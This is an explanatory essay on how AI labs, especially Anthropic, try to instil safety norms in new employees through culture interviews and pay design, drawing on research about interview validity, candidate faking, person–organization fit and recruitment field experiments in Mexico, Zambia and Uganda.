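# How AI labs pass safety norms to new hires: mission screening, onboarding and mentoring

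## The norms AI labs want new hires to hold

Frontier labs, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, develop the most capable general AI models. These companies began as small research groups, and some of their founders worried openly about the harm their technology might do. They now hire people by the thousand, and most newcomers will never work alongside a founder. So the labs try to pass on their early habits of caution by interviewing candidates about their motives, adjusting how they pay people, running onboarding sessions, circulating internal essays and counting on experienced colleagues to set an example.

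Reporters have covered Anthropic far more than the other labs on this subject, and its origin helps explain why founders might care so much about whom they hire. Seven people left OpenAI in December 2020 to start it, including Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice president of research and now Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, now its president. In 2024, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he denied that the group had left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or over selling models as such. He cared about doing these things cautiously and honestly, and about making safety more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting". He thought that arguing with someone else's vision was a waste of effort, and that it was better to "take some people you trust" and build the organization elsewhere.

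Amodei has since been blunter. In a Bloomberg interview, *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026), he said that disagreements about safety were real but would not have been enough to make him leave. He said he left because he no longer believed that OpenAI's leaders held the values they professed. The Decoder adds that Amodei led the GPT-3 project but found that the people at the top made the key decisions on governance, safety studies and release. All of this is a competitor's side of the story, so it is better evidence of what Anthropic's founders wanted than of how OpenAI behaved.

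If the trouble was that colleagues professed values they did not hold, different colleagues might have fixed it, but a better-written policy would not have. The founders could start with people they already knew. Daniela Amodei told a Stanford audience, in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published, that she and her brother had managed all the other co-founders between them at OpenAI, and that the group already knew how to give each other feedback. Strangers who join later lack that history. On the podcast, Dario Amodei said he would rather have 100 talented people who share the mission than 1,000 of whom 200 share it and 800 are random employees of big technology companies. In the larger group, he said, people don't fully trust each other, and the company needs "a lot of processes and a lot of guardrails" to make up for it.

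### Three situations

A safety norm is a shared expectation about how staff act when safety conflicts with speed, money or convenience. The conflict is essential because people take the safe course anyway when it is also quick and profitable, and they don't learn what they expect of each other.

Norms like this are part of safety culture, the characteristics and attitudes of an organization and its people that give safety problems "the attention warranted by their significance" ahead of other priorities. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident and defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991).

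If a lab has promised customers a launch date but a team hasn't finished testing whether the model can help people break into computer systems, the norm is to delay the launch. Daniela Amodei described something close to this at Stanford. Anthropic had held back a Mythos-class model because of what it could do in a cyberattack, and wanted more time for vulnerable software to be patched. She called it "uncomfortable" to refuse customers who wanted the model. But the company's leaders made that decision with the press watching, so it is weak evidence of how a team lead would handle a minor release that drew no outside attention. The pressure on that team lead to put the schedule ahead of safety is an old one. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what past disasters can teach AI developers, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recount how the US Navy dropped safety-critical work from the overhaul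 of the submarine USS Scorpion to return it to service faster, and then lost the vessel.

Suppose an engineer finds a bug in a test she ran last month. The bug made a model look safer than it is, and no one else is likely to notice. The norm is that she reports it. The IAEA panel wanted plant managers to encourage such reports and to treat errors mainly as something to learn from. It reserved discipline for gross negligence and repeated failings, and warned that sanctions must not teach people to conceal mistakes. By Kroll and colleagues' account, Silicon Valley Bank, by contrast, adjusted a finding to suit its plans. When a stress test showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond portfolio, its risk department changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later the bank collapsed for related reasons.

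In the last case, a newcomer thinks a senior researcher has called a model safe on weak evidence. The norm is to object, and to keep objecting if the answer is poor. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarizes research on organizations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear plants, where anyone may raise an alarm and halt operations. A newcomer at a lab can raise an alarm but cannot halt the work. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers warned repeatedly against launching in temperatures below those the rockets were built for, but managers launched anyway. Kroll and colleagues conclude that permission to object changes little unless the organization has agreed beforehand to treat certain objections as decisive.

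### From stated value to costly action

People can easily confuse stating a value, knowing a rule, holding a norm, and acting on that norm when doing so requires a sacrifice.

The easiest way for a lab to convey a value is to state it. Anthropic's careers page lists seven principles, including "Put the mission first", and calls the mission the "final arbiter" in its decisions. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, says the company's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. That statement has some legal force because a public benefit corporation must balance its purpose against its stockholders' financial interests. Readers can't learn much from either document about how an engineer will act just before a launch.

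Holding a norm takes more than remembering a rule. A new hire who holds a norm thinks the rule is right, or at least knows that respected colleagues expect it, and so applies it to cases its writers never foresaw. The nuclear panel had this difference in mind when it wrote that good practices fall short if staff apply them mechanically. It wanted people to ask before a task what could go wrong and whether they knew enough to proceed. A lab can use a quiz to check whether new hires can list every evaluation that must come before a release. A survey can try to measure their attitudes, but everybody taking it knows which answers look good.

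New hires may also act on a norm even when it means losing a bonus, missing a deadline or displeasing a manager. One of the panel's test questions is whether staff follow procedures strictly "even when quicker methods are available". Only this kind of behaviour is good evidence that a lab has passed on a norm, because when following the rule is easy, an engineer who holds the norm acts the same way as one who has only memorized the rule.

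It is also the hardest to observe, because the occasions are rare and mostly private. Someone who decides not to object leaves no record of the decision. Visible acts are ambiguous, since a launch can be delayed by a shortage of computing power, and a person who objects loudly may already have another job lined up. Nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture* quotes Edgar Schein, who studied organizational culture, advising investigators to look for places where conduct and official values disagree and then ask what is driving the conduct. Insiders sometimes point to such places. The blog post *Mission as Management* reports that when the head of Anthropic's safeguards research team resigned, the parting letter described "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". That is one person's view at the moment of leaving, but it concerns conduct, which can't be judged from the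 careers page.

### How a workforce comes to share norms

Following a norm against one's own interests does not show how a person came to hold it. An engineer who reports her own bug may have learned to do so at the lab, or she may already have had the habit when she joined.

The organizational psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed the best-known theory of the second possibility in "The people make the place" (1987). He held that the attributes of an organization's people fundamentally determine how it behaves. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) describes the cycle he proposed, in which organizations attract people who resemble those already there, hire the applicants who resemble them most, and lose the ones who turn out not to fit. Over years, this makes the staff psychologically more alike. On this theory, founders can have a lasting influence because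 the first people they choose affect who applies next.

Schneider's theory gives a lab two routes to shared norms. Selection, which here covers both attraction and hiring in his cycle, shapes the workforce through who applies and whom the lab hires. Attrition shapes it through who leaves. Socialization, the process by which newcomers learn what an organization expects and come to act on it, is a third route outside his cycle. For example, all ten members of a team might be willing to hold back a launch over an unfinished test. Some may have applied because they already thought that way, while others saw a colleague praised for delaying a release. Someone who would have shipped may have left last year, tired of losing the argument. An outsider who met the team couldn't tell which route produced the agreement.

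The lab has good reason to want to know, since selection and socialization fail in different ways. Selection depends on telling sincere candidates from those who have merely prepared well. There is a precedent for it in the nuclear panel's 1991 recommendation that operators consider attitudes to safety when they appoint and promote staff. But Jackson and Chung point out that people often infer a stranger's personality from social cues such as age, ethnicity and education, so an interviewer looking for shared values may end up rewarding a shared background. Socialization takes time and requires enough people who already hold the norm, because if the lab hires too quickly, newcomers learn from each other instead.

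Attrition is the hardest of these to control, and it can work against safety. A lab may lose the people who find its caution tiresome, or those who find the lab too lax. For example, Anthropic's founders look like a group of like-minded people who selected each other, but OpenAI also lost seven colleagues with strong views on safety when they left. If Schneider is right, their departure should have changed OpenAI as well as creating a rival, though we can't tell from the founders' own accounts whether it did.

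Kroll and colleagues warn labs against concluding that they can install a safety culture because they can buy or schedule much of what these routes involve, such as an interview, an onboarding week or a mentor for each new hire. They borrow the point from the sociologist Susan Silbey, who noticed that engineers tend to treat culture as if it were an operating system. In their view, culture affects which safety actions people see as possible and legitimate, but it doesn't carry those actions out, and no single element of it reduces risk by a predictable amount. They accept that some kinds of team training improve safety substantially when they help people get past rank and rigid roles, but they deny that such measures work regardless of the incentives and lines of authority around them.

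These authors are unsympathetic to the labs' mission. They reject the idea of AI as a disaster in itself, which motivated much of the early concern at places like Anthropic, and want attention on harms from systems already in use. But their argument about organizations doesn't depend on that view, and the nuclear panel reached a similar position from inside an industry it wanted to preserve. The panel defined safety culture as half individual attitudes and half a framework that management has to provide, with clear responsibilities, adequate resources and regular audits. In Dario Amodei's thought experiment, processes and guardrails are what a company needs when it has failed to hire the right people, whereas a nuclear operator would want them even with the right people.

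### What kinds of evidence exist

The panel predicted that any organization shown a description of good safety culture would reply, "But this is what we do already". Much of the public evidence on AI labs is roughly of this sort because it consists of company statements, which show what a lab wants people to believe it values. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published safety policies of twelve AI companies. Eight scored 10% or lower on risk culture. Anthropic scored 50%, with credit for promising regular mandatory training in information security. The grades measure what companies have put in writing, so a lab with excellent habits but a sparse written policy would score badly.

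Press accounts get closer to daily life in the labs. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Dario Amodei worried people were joining Anthropic for the wrong reasons, and Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described the company's break with parts of the safety movement that helped create it. But such reporting relies heavily on anonymous staff. Readers can't check their accounts, and the people who talk to reporters may be unhappier or more loyal than their colleagues.

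A few former employees write under their own names. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) describes eight months in a junior role in 2022 and 2023. Vendrov acknowledges taking few notes at the time, remembering the emotional moments best, and leaving out whatever would breach the spirit of confidentiality agreements. Comparable accounts from other labs are even rarer, so much of what is presented as knowledge about AI labs in general is based on Anthropic alone.

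The remaining evidence comes from research on other organizations, such as nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and ordinary businesses. Its methods are often much better, because researchers could watch people at work or follow them over time. Whether the findings apply to AI labs is a matter of judgment. Engineers have studied the hazards of nuclear plants for decades, while a lab may release several new models in a year without fully understanding any of them.

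Outside inspectors with access to the labs could narrow the gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that they judge whether a lab's staff actively look for hidden flaws before those flaws cause an incident, not just whether the lab has safety policies. Audits of how AI organizations handle safety are currently uncommon, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

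## Values interviews and what they can detect

A values interview covers a candidate's ethics, motives and views. Anthropic calls its own the culture interview. A lab that wants to hire people who already hold its safety norms has to guess how a candidate will act when caution requires sacrifice. It can't recreate that situation in an interview, so it asks candidates about it and judges from a few hours of conversation.

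### Anthropic's culture interview

Screening begins on the application form. In May 2025, according to Fortune (2025), Anthropic asked applicants to explain in 200 to 400 words why they wanted to work there, without using AI, so that the company could judge their own communication skills. Anthropic has since relaxed this rule, and its *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* encourages candidates to use Claude, its AI model, to polish their applications and prepare for interviews, as long as the experience and thinking are their own. It still bans AI tools during live interviews unless it says otherwise, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*, which summarizes a longer Bloomberg Businessweek feature.

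Candidates then go through up to five rounds of interviews and tests. All of them take the culture interview, according to Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question*, and an employee nominated for the task conducts it. In the early days, a co-founder could talk to a candidate personally. When Vendrov was deciding whether to join in 2022, one of the co-founders took him into an office after lunch for a long, casual talk about how to make AI go well, and told him flatly that he was wrong about the government. Vendrov later thought that this was when he decided to join. Founders can't do that with thousands of recruits, so the company now depends on the judgment of the employees it nominates.

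A former employee told Axios that these interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a full script, which may be why candidates remember the best-known question differently. One recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic someday gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero as a result. Others remember a milder question about safety trade-offs that might reduce revenue. Daniela Amodei has said that the company has held a culture interview since its first day, but two former employees said that the best-known question was not part of it in their time. Posts on Blind, a site where employees write anonymously about their workplaces, suggest that candidates were hearing it in 2025, by which time investors valued the company at $61.5 billion.

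Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral dilemma they have faced and how they handled it. They reportedly ask for an unusual belief too, which the candidate must defend under pressure. Jo Constantz, who wrote the Businessweek feature, told Bloomberg Television that the amount of introspection surprises some people. They expect to talk about a project and how it went, but end up discussing past decisions and how they felt about them afterwards. The programme's presenter said candidates found the interview more like therapy.

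The Decoder reports that failing Anthropic's culture interview more or less ends a candidate's chances, however well the other rounds went. The Information found that Anthropic gives its behavioural interview more weight than other firms do, and puts more emphasis on ethics. A recruiter told one engineer that only a small percentage of applicants get through it unscathed. This doesn't give us a pass rate, because recruiters have reasons to say such things to people they hope will prepare properly, and "unscathed" might mean passing without raising a single doubt. Dario Amodei has also said that the company turned away very talented people for reasons other than talent, according to Moneycontrol's Hindi article *टैलेंट के बावजूद नौकरी नहीं* (2026). If so, Anthropic loses talented candidates through its screening, which at least suggests that the interview affects who gets hired.

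The same engineer told The Information that recruiters also ask many candidates' former colleagues and friends about the candidates' character. Anthropic tells applicants on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that it can't give feedback on interviews and that they may apply again after 12 months, or sooner if their experience or skills change materially.

Other labs have said much less. The closest comparison is Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded with two others in 2024. Reuters reported in September 2024 that the company had about ten employees, and that its co-founder Daniel Gross said they spent hours vetting candidates for "good character". Gross wanted people drawn to the work and not to the hype around it. In a company that small, the founders can spend hours on each candidate, and they don't need to write down what they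 mean by character because they judge it themselves. Gross left for Meta the following year, so this account of the lab's early hiring may not describe what it does now.

OpenAI's guide for applicants has listed alignment with the company's mission among the qualities it looks for, alongside more ordinary ones such as collaboration and openness to feedback. That shows a mission screen of some kind, meaning any hiring step that tests whether a candidate shares the organization's stated purpose. It doesn't show what interviewers ask or whether a poor answer would rule out an otherwise strong candidate. Even less is known about Google DeepMind's questions. The people who spoke to The Information compared the labs and said that, in their experience, most firms use the behavioural interview to check that the candidate has basic social skills and can work with others. So the culture interview may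 be unusual, but other labs' silence doesn't show that they ask nothing about safety.

### What the questions are supposed to measure

An interviewer who comes away impressed may be responding to several things, and only some of them have to do with safety.

Skill is harder to fake in an interview than values are. A candidate who can't program won't produce a working program by guessing what the examiner wants. When asked about values, though, a candidate can often work out the preferred answer from the company's website and then needs only to say it convincingly.

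Likeability is harder to keep out of the assessment. Constantz said that many companies use the culture interview as "kind of a vibe check" to make sure the candidate isn't odd. She thought Anthropic was looking for people who think differently and push back, but also for people who suit a very defined idea of its culture. Some of the traits its managers say they want are matters of temperament. In *The architect behind Claude Code reveals the three things Anthropic looks for* (Burleigh, 2026), Boris Cherny, who runs the coding product Claude Code, listed a generalist's range, a low ego, and an empiricist's readiness to drop an idea when the data or a customer contradict it. A low ego probably helps an engineer admit that she made a mistake in a safety test. But a modest and curious person may have no opinion on whether a launch should wait, and an interviewer who enjoyed the conversation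 may not notice. Jackson and Chung's warning about social cues applies here too, since a shared education makes conversation easier and can be mistaken for shared values.

The share-price question comes close to testing loyalty, that is, whether the candidate will stand by the company whatever it decides. In the reported version, Anthropic's leaders have already made the decision, for good reasons, and the candidate only has to accept it. Someone who cares about safety and someone who simply trusts the leadership would both give the reassuring answer.

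Reversing the question would help distinguish candidates who hold the safety norm from those who are only loyal to the company. An interviewer could ask how they would react if the company released a model they believed was unsafe and the stock tripled. Candidates who hold the norm should be unhappy and want to object, while loyal ones would have no more reason to complain than before. Anthropic may well ask something like this, since The Decoder says the company expects candidates to think critically about Anthropic itself, which a pure loyalty test would discourage. But because questions vary between interviewers, some candidates may face both versions and others only the one they could answer well out of loyalty.

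### A candidate who would mind losing the money

One applicant wrote on Blind that when asked the share-price question, "I was honest and said no," explaining that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero and that they wanted to do the most good and stay ethical while building a business that could sustain itself. The applicant got the impression that the interviewer didn't like this. The post is anonymous, and a nervous candidate's impression is poor evidence of how the interviewer scored the answer, but the answer deserves attention because many decent people would give it.

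A candidate can be upset about losing money and still hold the safety norm. An engineer with a mortgage who would hate to see her shares become worthless, but would still argue for stopping the launch, gives good evidence that she holds it. A colleague who is already rich and would hardly notice the loss gives weaker evidence, because he wouldn't feel he was giving anything up. An interviewer who treats distress as a sign of the wrong priorities will favour people who are wealthy, haven't thought about the loss, or are willing to lie.

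The second half of the applicant's answer is weaker. The applicant was asked to assume that safety and the business conflict, but replied by hoping to have both. An interviewer could reasonably worry that somebody who won't accept a hypothetical conflict might also find reasons, in the week before a launch, to believe that no real one exists. But the applicant may just have been uncomfortable and said something agreeable, and the reported answer isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

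Part of the problem is that the question, as reported, is about how the candidate would feel. An interviewer could instead ask what the candidate would have done the day before the decision, knowing what would be lost, and whether they have ever given up something they wanted for a similar reason. A principled candidate who would be upset can still answer these questions well.

Marking applicants down for admitting that money matters to them would also teach others to deny it, because applicants share their interview experiences. Over time the lab would hire fewer people who volunteer unwelcome truths. It badly needs such people, because a bug that makes a model look safer than it is may come to light only if the engineer who wrote it speaks up.

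### How well interviews predict behaviour

Psychologists have studied hiring methods for about a century, mostly by comparing candidates' scores with their later performance at work. They report the relationship as a correlation, which is 0 when scores don't predict performance and 1 when they predict it perfectly.

In these studies, researchers can usually measure the performance only of people the employer hired, whose scores tend to be closer together than those of all applicants. This hides part of the relationship between scores and performance, so researchers correct their estimates upwards. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that the usual corrections were much too large. One common error was to apply a single correction to every study, including those that tested existing employees. The employer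 had hired these people by some other method, which had hardly narrowed the range of their scores on the new test. Sackett and colleagues acknowledged that they had used and taught the faulty methods themselves.

Their revised estimates were typically lower by 0.10 to 0.20. Structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale, had the highest correlation with performance of all the methods they reviewed, at 0.42. The correlation for unstructured interviews was 0.19. Suppose that scores and performance both follow a bell curve and an employer picks someone from the top half of the interview scores. That person has a little under a two-in-three chance of being in the top half of performers if the interview was structured, and about a 56% chance if it was unstructured, compared with 50% for a random pick.

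The culture interview lies between the two, since interviewers have suggested questions but may depart from them. This lets a good interviewer follow up an interesting answer, but it also makes candidates harder to compare. The research suggests that employers usually lose more from this flexibility than they gain. Anthropic could be an exception if it trains its interviewers closely and has them score answers in the same way, but outsiders don't know whether it does.

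A bigger difficulty in applying these figures to safety is that they concern job performance, which researchers mostly measure by supervisors' ratings. An engineer who delays a release to finish a test may get a worse rating for it. Nobody has comparable data on whether people who gave good answers about ethics later held back a product against their own interests, because such cases are rare and few employers record them. The 0.42 figure is evidence that a well-run interview can pick up something real about a person, but it isn't an estimate of how well any interview detects a safety norm, and the true figure for that could easily be lower.

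Research on person–organization fit, which measures how well a person's values match the organization's, is closer to what a mission screen is meant to assess. In 2005 Amy Kristof-Brown, Ryan Zimmerman and Erin Johnson combined the results of 172 studies of how people fit their jobs and workplaces. Fit with the organization had a correlation of 0.44 with job satisfaction and 0.51 with commitment to the employer, but only 0.07 with overall job performance. In a 2006 review of whether employers should use fit in hiring, Winfred Arthur and colleagues found correlations of 0.15 with performance and 0.24 with turnover. They concluded that employers who select for fit should hold their measures to the same standards as any other employment test.

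People whose values match their employer's are happier and somewhat likelier to stay, but they do their jobs about as well as everyone else. Even the stronger results need some discounting, because many of the studies asked employees about fit and satisfaction in the same survey, and people who enjoy their jobs tend to report both. A match in values is still useful to a lab because people who stay have time to learn its norms and teach them. But commitment to an employer could make someone more willing to raise an unwelcome safety problem or more reluctant to embarrass the company, and the fit studies didn't measure which.

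### Faking

These studies describe interviews as employers ordinarily conduct them, with candidates who are trying to make a good impression. *Measuring Faking in the Employment Interview* (Levashina and Campion, 2007) examines how far candidates go to do this. It defines faking as consciously distorting answers to get a better score or otherwise create a favourable impression. This definition excludes honest self-promotion, such as describing a real achievement clearly, but includes much that falls short of lying, such as giving one reason for leaving a job and leaving out two others.

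More than 90% of the undergraduate job candidates they studied had faked in this sense. For conduct closer to outright lying, the proportion ranged from 28% to 75%. The 90% figure is often quoted without its context. Purdue University's *Purdue study may help employers uncover truth in job interviews* (2008) applied it to "job candidates" generally, although the participants were students reporting on their own interviews. Experienced engineers may fake less, or they may fake more skillfully.

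The kind of faking matters more here than the total. Levashina and Campion sorted faking into mild exaggeration, invention, concealment and ingratiation, and they counted pretending to share the interviewer's opinions as ingratiation. When 260 students in their final years rated how far they had done such things, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (to a very great extent), the items on feigned agreement averaged between 2.3 and 2.7. The items on making up or borrowing experiences averaged between 1.35 and 2.2. These students seem to have been more willing to fake an opinion than to fake experience, which is a problem for an interview about opinions. This may be because employers can check a job history but not what a candidate used to believe.

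In their last experiment, answers to questions about past behaviour were harder to fake than answers about imagined situations. By that standard, Anthropic's question about a moral quandary the candidate has faced is better designed than its hypothetical question about the share price. It is easier to give a noble answer to a hypothetical because the candidate doesn't have to keep straight the other people and consequences that a true story involves.

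Follow-up questions also increased faking in the experiment. Most interviewers would expect the opposite, and the result is awkward for an interview known for pressing candidates. Probing may tell candidates what the interviewer cares about, or those who have exaggerated once may feel obliged to support the story with more. This is one experiment, and a skilled interviewer who knows the subject may do better than average. Still, the result suggests that a lab shouldn't assume that pressing candidates makes them more honest.

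Faking seems to help candidates, at least sometimes. In Levashina and Campion's study of real interviews, candidates' faking scores were related to whether they got a second interview or a job offer. But Buehl, Melchers and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Tell me sweet little lies* that relatively few studies had examined how much faking changes interviewers' evaluations. Since nearly everyone fakes a little, faking might also affect who gets hired less than its prevalence suggests, and the concern is the candidates who fake the most.

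Some misleading answers are sincere. Levashina and Campion set aside self-deception, in which people describe themselves flatteringly and believe it. A 26-year-old who has never owned valuable shares may sincerely say that losing them wouldn't matter. She is predicting how she will behave when she has more money and perhaps a family to support, and she has little to base the prediction on. An interviewer's skill at spotting liars wouldn't help here.

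### The coaching market

Levashina and Campion proposed that faking in interviews depends on a candidate's capacity, willingness and opportunity. Employers can reduce the opportunity by structuring the interview, though Levashina and Campion thought some elements of structure might make faking worse. High pay at the leading labs gives candidates a reason to fake, and a coaching trade has emerged that can teach them how.

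Applicants to Anthropic who pay for private coaching spend $4,600 on average, according to Bloomberg. Constantz said that some services supply materials on the questions to expect, and that others run mock interviews. The Decoder reports that current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic do some of the coaching, anonymously. The price is small compared with the salaries on offer, which reach $850,000 before any shares. Aline Lerner, whose company Interviewing.io sells interview preparation, has an interest in promoting it, but she was right when she told Bloomberg that it makes sense to spend a few thousand dollars if your salary then goes up by $200,000.

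It isn't clear how much of the money goes on the culture interview. Much of it presumably pays for practice for the technical rounds, where coaching is less of a worry because a candidate who learns to solve harder problems has gained a real skill. Coaching for a values interview can also be innocent. A shy engineer who once refused to sign off on a flawed report may need help to tell that story in three minutes. But the same practice would teach another candidate which sort of story to tell.

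Coaches who work at the labs make this worse, because they may know what interviewers reward. If an Anthropic employee is secretly selling preparation for the company's culture interview, that employee has presumably passed it, so the interview may fail to screen out people willing to undermine it. Anthropic refuses to give feedback, which probably slows coaches down because they have to work out from clients' memories why one answer worked and another didn't. The company also invites everyone to prepare with Claude, which gives applicants who can't spend thousands of dollars some of the same help. This is fairer to them but doesn't make rehearsed answers easier to recognize.

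### How screening errors add up

Even a fairly good interview passes many of the wrong people when there are many of them, and an example with invented numbers shows how quickly coaching can make the interview less reliable. Suppose 100 finalists all have the skills for the job. Forty are sincere, meaning they would act on a safety norm even at some disadvantage to themselves, and 60 are not. The interview passes 80% of the sincere finalists and 30% of the rest, and the lab hires everyone who passes.

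The lab then hires 32 sincere people and 18 others. Of the 50 new employees, 64% are sincere, compared with 40% of the finalists, so the interview helped. If coaching raises the pass rate of the others from 30% to 60%, the lab still hires 32 sincere people, but it also hires 36 of the others. The sincere share drops to 47%, only a little better than the 40% expected without a culture interview. The table adds two variations.

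| What happens | Sincere candidates who pass | Others who pass | People hired | Sincere share of those hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No values interview | 40 of 40 | 60 of 60 | 100 | 40% |
| Interview, no coaching | 32 of 40 | 18 of 60 | 50 | 64% |
| Coaching helps only the others | 32 of 40 | 36 of 60 | 68 | 47% |
| Coaching helps everyone | 38 of 40 | 36 of 60 | 74 | 51% |
| Coaching helps the others, and interviewers mark down candour | 24 of 40 | 36 of 60 | 60 | 40% |

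In the last row, interviewers reject some sincere people for admitting, as the applicant on Blind did, that they would mind losing the money. Both groups now pass at the same rate, 60%, so the interview no longer helps the lab tell them apart. The lab turns away 40 skilled people and gets the same mixture it would have got by drawing lots. Its interviewers might not notice, because they would still be rejecting two candidates in five and would have a reason for each rejection.

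The proportion of hires who are sincere depends on the proportion of applicants who are sincere and on the ratio between the two groups' pass rates. A sincere candidate is 2.7 times as likely to pass as an insincere one without coaching, but only 1.3 times as likely with it. A tougher interview helps only if it fails insincere candidates disproportionately. If a stricter interviewer halves both pass rates, the lab hires half as many people and the proportion who are sincere stays the same.

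The proportion of sincere finalists may also fall as a lab becomes famous and its stock valuable. Dario Amodei reportedly has roughly this fear about newer employees. If only 20 of the 100 finalists are sincere, the resulting workforce is 40% sincere when candidates are uncoached and 25% when they are coached. Amodei's example of a company he wouldn't want was one where 200 of 1,000 people share the mission, or 20%. Under these assumptions, a lab could interview every candidate about values and still end up close to that figure.

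Real candidates don't divide into two groups. Most people would probably give up some things for safety but not everything, and the same person may speak up under one manager and keep quiet under another. The example also leaves out other sources of information, such as the former colleagues Anthropic's recruiters talk to. Suppose these conversations also clear 80% of the sincere and 30% of the rest, and that their errors are independent of the interview's. Starting again from 40 sincere finalists, a lab that requires candidates to pass both would hire a group that is 83% sincere without coaching and 70% with it. A former colleague may have seen what the candidate did when a deadline conflicted with a test, and coaching can't change what they saw. Friends are a weaker source because they want the candidate to get the job and may share the candidate's flattering self-image.

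A lab could replace some of these invented numbers with real ones. Anthropic uses Claude to transcribe interviews and analyse hiring figures, so it probably has much of the material it would need to check whether people who did well in the culture interview were more likely, years later, to report their own mistakes or object to a weak safety case. That check would not show how rejected candidates would have behaved. To estimate how many sincere candidates it rejects, the lab would have to hire some who narrowly failed, without telling managers which hires had failed, and compare their behaviour with that of other hires.

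## Pay, shares and the reasons people apply

Values interviewers can choose only among the people who applied, and pay affects who applies. High pay can attract an engineer who has no interest in a lab's mission, while low pay can deter someone who cares deeply about it but has a family to support and a better offer elsewhere.

### How pay sorts applicants

Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, studied organizations such as public bureaucracies and nonprofits, where many employees believe in their employer's purpose. They argued that an employer whose staff share its mission has less need for bonuses and other strong financial incentives, because the staff already want the work to succeed. They also warned that matching staff to the mission this closely can make an organization conservative and resistant to innovation.

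If people who believe in a mission will work for less, an employer might use low pay to find them. Suppose a lab pays $300,000 a year and every qualified engineer could earn $500,000 elsewhere. Only people willing to give up $200,000 a year to work on the mission would apply. If the lab raised its pay to $500,000, people who don't care about the mission at all would have no reason to stay away.

This example assumes that committed people have the same alternatives as everyone else. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) presents a model in which higher wages lower the average motivation of applicants if motivation is unrelated to what a person could earn elsewhere. But higher wages raise it if more motivated people could also earn more elsewhere, and those earnings rise faster than their motivation. For example, one engineer might value the mission at $100,000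 a year and be able to earn $300,000 elsewhere, while another values it at $200,000 and could earn $600,000. At a salary of $250,000, only the first applies. The lab has to offer at least $400,000 to attract the second, more motivated engineer.

It takes evidence as well as theory to tell which case a lab is in. Economists have run experiments on the question, but they studied government and charity jobs in poorer places.

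### Three field experiments

Dal Bó and colleagues ran their experiment in 2011, when Mexico's federal government was hiring 350 community development agents to work in some of the country's most marginalized municipalities. Recruiters advertised in 106 localities, offering 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) in 65 chosen at random and 3,750 pesos in the other 41. The 2,254 people who turned up took a three-hour exam covering reasoning, personality and attitudes to public service.

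Applicants in the higher-wage localities had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs and did better on the reasoning test. They also scored slightly higher on a standard questionnaire about public service motivation, so the better wage doesn't seem to have attracted people who cared less. But they were roughly ten percentage points less likely than the others to report having done charity work, and only about as likely to report having volunteered in the past year. All of this is self-reported, although people are probably less willing to invent charity work than to agree with a statement about civic duty.

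Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, varied the career prospects advertised to applicants instead of the pay. In 2010 Zambia's government was recruiting health workers for a new post that involved visiting households in remote areas. Recruitment posters in half of the 48 districts read "Want to serve your community?" Those in the other half presented the job as a step towards becoming a nurse or clinical officer. No poster mentioned the wage. All the recruits then trained together for a year and learned about the same career prospects, so any later difference in their work should come from who had applied and whom the government had chosen.

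The career posters attracted applicants with better exam results. These applicants scored lower on average on a measure of attachment to their community (2.34 against 2.51), but a gap of that size could easily be chance. Among the applicants with the best exam results there was no gap. Ashraf and colleagues' explanation is that able people have other options, so an able person who still wants to be a village health worker probably cares about the work. The selection panels gave a lot of weight to ability, so the people they hired were more capable and cared just as much. Those recruits made 29% more household visits, and the share of underweight young children in their districts fell by 25% relative to the other districts.

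The third experiment had a worse result for employers who pay well. Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, studied villages in Uganda where BRAC, a large development charity, was recruiting health promoters. The promoters would provide basic health services without a salary but keep a margin on the household goods they sold, such as soap and salt. Existing promoters' earnings varied widely, so Deserranno could truthfully advertise the same job with the highest, average or lowest earnings. According to J-PAL, a research centre that promotes such experiments, the leaflets listed earnings of up to 200,000 shillings a month (about $59) for the high-pay group and up to 30,000 (about $9) for the medium-pay group.

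Deserranno found that advertising higher earnings brought in 36% more applicants but discouraged people with strong social motives. In an earlier version of the study, included in *Essays in Development Economics*, Deserranno (2015) reported that people who had volunteered in the health sector were 36% less likely to apply when the leaflet promised high pay than when it promised low pay. When given the chance to donate privately to a health charity, new recruits from the high-pay villages gave 55% less. They were also 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years. Some were probably disappointed to earn less than they had hoped, but the differences in quitting shrank by 40% once Deserranno accounted for how socially motivated the recruits were.

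### Why the results differ

The Ugandan villagers didn't know BRAC or the job, so they used the pay to guess what the work would be like. In a separate survey of more than 6,800 people, Deserranno found that those who heard about high earnings were 17% more likely to see the job as one that people do for money. The Mexicans and Zambians were applying to their own governments, where a decent wage or a career ladder probably doesn't suggest that the job is mostly selling products.

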